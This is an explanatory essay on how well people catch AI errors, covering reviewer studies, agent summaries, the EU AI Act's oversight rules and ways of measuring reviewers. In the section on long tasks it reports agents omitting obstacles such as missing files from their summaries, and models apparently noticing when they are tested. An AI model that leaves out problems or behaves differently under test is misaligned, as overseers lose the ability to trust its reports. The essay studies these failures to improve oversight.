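Replacing refusals with wrong answers makes a reviewer's job harder even if the reviewer is no more gullible, because anyone can see that a refusal isn't an answer. For example, an old model might get 40 of 100 questions right, avoid 40 and get 20 wrong, while a new one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. A reviewer who accepts 30% of wrong answers would let through 6 from the old model and 10 or 11 from the new one.

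Zhou and colleagues also asked online participants, mostly non-experts, to mark responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. Participants typically mistook between 10% and 40% of wrong answers for correct ones, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all…*. José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, concluded that "humans are not able to supervise these models". That goes further than the figures support, since participants typically didn't mark most of the wrong answers as correct. The main analysis groups participants' mistakes by question difficulty, so it doesn't show whether people found GPT-4's errors harder to catch than GPT-3's.

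Reviewers who check only the hard questions to save time would miss some errors, because the models still failed on some easy questions, and most of GPT-4's improvement over its predecessor was on harder ones. People could safely rely on their own checking only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where an answer takes seconds to verify. In other subjects, they could recognise the hard questions but still accepted many wrong answers to them.

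These are old models, and the study left out any that used tools or reasoned at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues published a companion document with dozens of similar failures by systems such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those examples are anecdotes, and the systems also date from 2024. The trend toward avoiding fewer questions has not continued in every newer model. Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, refused or only partly answered more than a third of Artificial Analysis's difficult questions.

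Newer evidence suggests that the remaining errors may be harder for people to catch. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models answered nearly every multiple-choice question correctly. Their few errors were mostly in probability calculations and in areas where the science is still changing, which are also difficult for human reviewers. On the hardest questions, different model families gave identical wrong answers, so a reviewer who asked a second chatbot might have received the same mistake.

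Other failures are easy to see. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models three times each on marking medical assessments. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. A reviewer would notice a failed run, but one who had checked only a successful run would have had no warning that the model could fail.

None of this work measures whether people accept a larger share of errors from this year's models than from last year's. Wen and colleagues showed in an experiment that RLHF training can increase that share, but they withheld information from two of the three models.

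### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, even if each one stays as easy to spot. The radiologists showed the same pattern with rare cancers. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the effect of rarity in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by asking people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

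People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to require stronger evidence before they report a target. This is partly reasonable, like deferring to a source that is usually right. But it means a reviewer's record with a poor model poorly predicts how they will do with a good one. In the table, the trusting reviewer catches about one error per 1,000 answers from the better model. At that rate, someone who reads 100 answers a day would catch about one error every two working weeks.

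Attention also declines over time, an effect researchers call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. After about half an hour they missed noticeably more of the double jumps. Reading a chatbot's answers is more varied than watching a dial, so the decline may be slower.

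In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied a task closer to AI review. Participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. They noticed about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. A chatbot that makes the same small number of mistakes every week may therefore be especially hard to supervise.

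### Reviewing long work through the model's own summary

A person can read a short reply in full. An AI agent, a model that uses software to carry out tasks, may work for hours, open hundreds of files and then report back in a few paragraphs, which are often all the reviewer reads. Suppose the travel company asks an agent to check 300 insurance policies, and 40 of the files won't open. If the agent checks the other 260 and writes that the policies comply with the rules, the reviewer can't tell from the summary that 40 were never checked.

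Current models do leave problems out of their accounts of their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, so a model can behave better during a task even if it describes the task less completely.

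OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this subject under the heading "Blocker Deception", but an unintended omission misleads a reviewer just as much as a deliberate one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, the published results may not match what reviewers see at work.

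Some failures are visible even if the summary doesn't mention them. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of tasks that ended too soon, unproductive loops and confusing responses. OpenAI believes that some of these testers missed last-minute improvements. Unlike a task that visibly stops halfway, a missing file won't draw complaints from testers who don't know about it.

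If m is the share of serious problems that the summary mentions, and F is the share of those that the reviewer overlooks, then

share of problems missed = (1 − m) + m × F

If the summary mentions 80% of the problems (m) and the reviewer overlooks 10% of those (F), the reviewer misses 28% of all the problems. If m falls to 60%, the reviewer misses 46%. Even someone who reads the summary perfectly misses 1 − m, because extra care or training can't reveal problems the summary leaves out. To catch those, the reviewer needs evidence that the model didn't write, such as the software's own list of opened files, or has to inspect some of the underlying work.

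A model's behaviour is also hardest to anticipate on long tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that models became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting, and that in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Unlike recurring mistakes, erratic failures follow no pattern that reviewers can learn to look for.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and marking exams. A chatbot that answers general travel questions would not normally count as high-risk.

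Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

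The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company should therefore check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to its system.

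Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could warn reviewers about automation bias and give them an override button, and those reviewers might still accept 60% of the wrong answers. Awareness does not fully protect them, since wrong recommendations in the Pakistan trial misled doctors who had just had 20 hours of training in using AI.

The article sets a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Two reviewers like the one in the first example, either of whom could block an answer, would let through about 7 of 20 errors if their mistakes were unrelated, and about 9 if the correlation between their mistakes was 0.4. They would also reject 58 correct answers between them if their mistakes on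 those answers were unrelated.

### Can review make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 of them and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which research suggests people can't do reliably. The promise of human oversight then helps an agency justify a faulty or controversial algorithm. If the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved its output.

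Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then have a chance to review and reject the plan. Usually, an agency introduces a system first and assumes that its staff will catch the errors.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes several roles for a person in an automated decision besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons for the decision or being accountable for it. European data protection law also gives people the right, in many fully automated decisions, to ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

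Appeals also partly avoid the problem with rare errors. Suppose 12 of 963 approved decisions are wrong. If half the people with a wrong decision appeal and 2% of the others do, there will be about 25 appeals, six of them against wrong decisions. The person who hears the appeals sees an error in almost one case in four instead of one in 80, and the people appealing can supply facts that the first reviewer didn't have. But people appeal only if they suspect something is wrong. Someone who is refused a loan knows about the refusal, but the woman in Leeds has no reason to complain because she believes she needs insurance.

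The argument about responsibility is weaker. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how operators can take the blame for failures of automated systems they barely controlled. An employee with three minutes per case and a target to meet is in that position. Holding reviewers responsible is fair only if they have the time, information and authority to reach a different decision. Even then, it doesn't show that they catch many errors, so Green's demand for evidence still applies.

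### How an organisation can measure its reviewers

An organisation can get some of this evidence by adding seeded errors to the ordinary review queue. It needs about 90 seeded errors to estimate a false acceptance rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, finding 90 natural errors would mean checking about 4,500 answers.

Seeding errors works best if they are rare and realistic. Adding 100 to a queue of 1,000 answers would raise the error rate from 2% to about 11%, and reviewers would probably become more alert. Adding 100 to a queue of 10,000 would raise it only to about 3%. The organisation can reuse its own model's earlier mistakes, since invented ones may be easier to spot. It must also make sure that no seeded error reaches a customer.

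Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that it did so. Such feedback may also train people. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of searches with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets later.

Seeded errors can't reveal mistakes that nobody in the organisation has thought of. To find those, a second person can answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's verdict. If 1.2% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about six errors. Six errors are enough to show what kinds get through, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. If the second person gets 3% of the questions wrong, they would also raise about 15 false alarms, so someone has to settle each disagreement by checking a reliable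 source.

Records of overrides, in which a reviewer rejected or changed an answer, are easier to collect but easy to misread. The reviewer in the first example overrides 3.7% of answers. Someone who rejected answers at random could have the same rate, and a perfect reviewer would have a lower rate of 2%. The organisation should therefore also record whether each override was right. In this example, about 21% would be. If managers reward a high override rate alone, reviewers can raise it by rejecting more good answers.

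Each record should include the model version, because a reviewer's results with one version may not hold for the next. An organisation that updates its chatbot in March can't rely on an audit from January, especially if the new version makes fewer mistakes and reviewers have begun to expect none.
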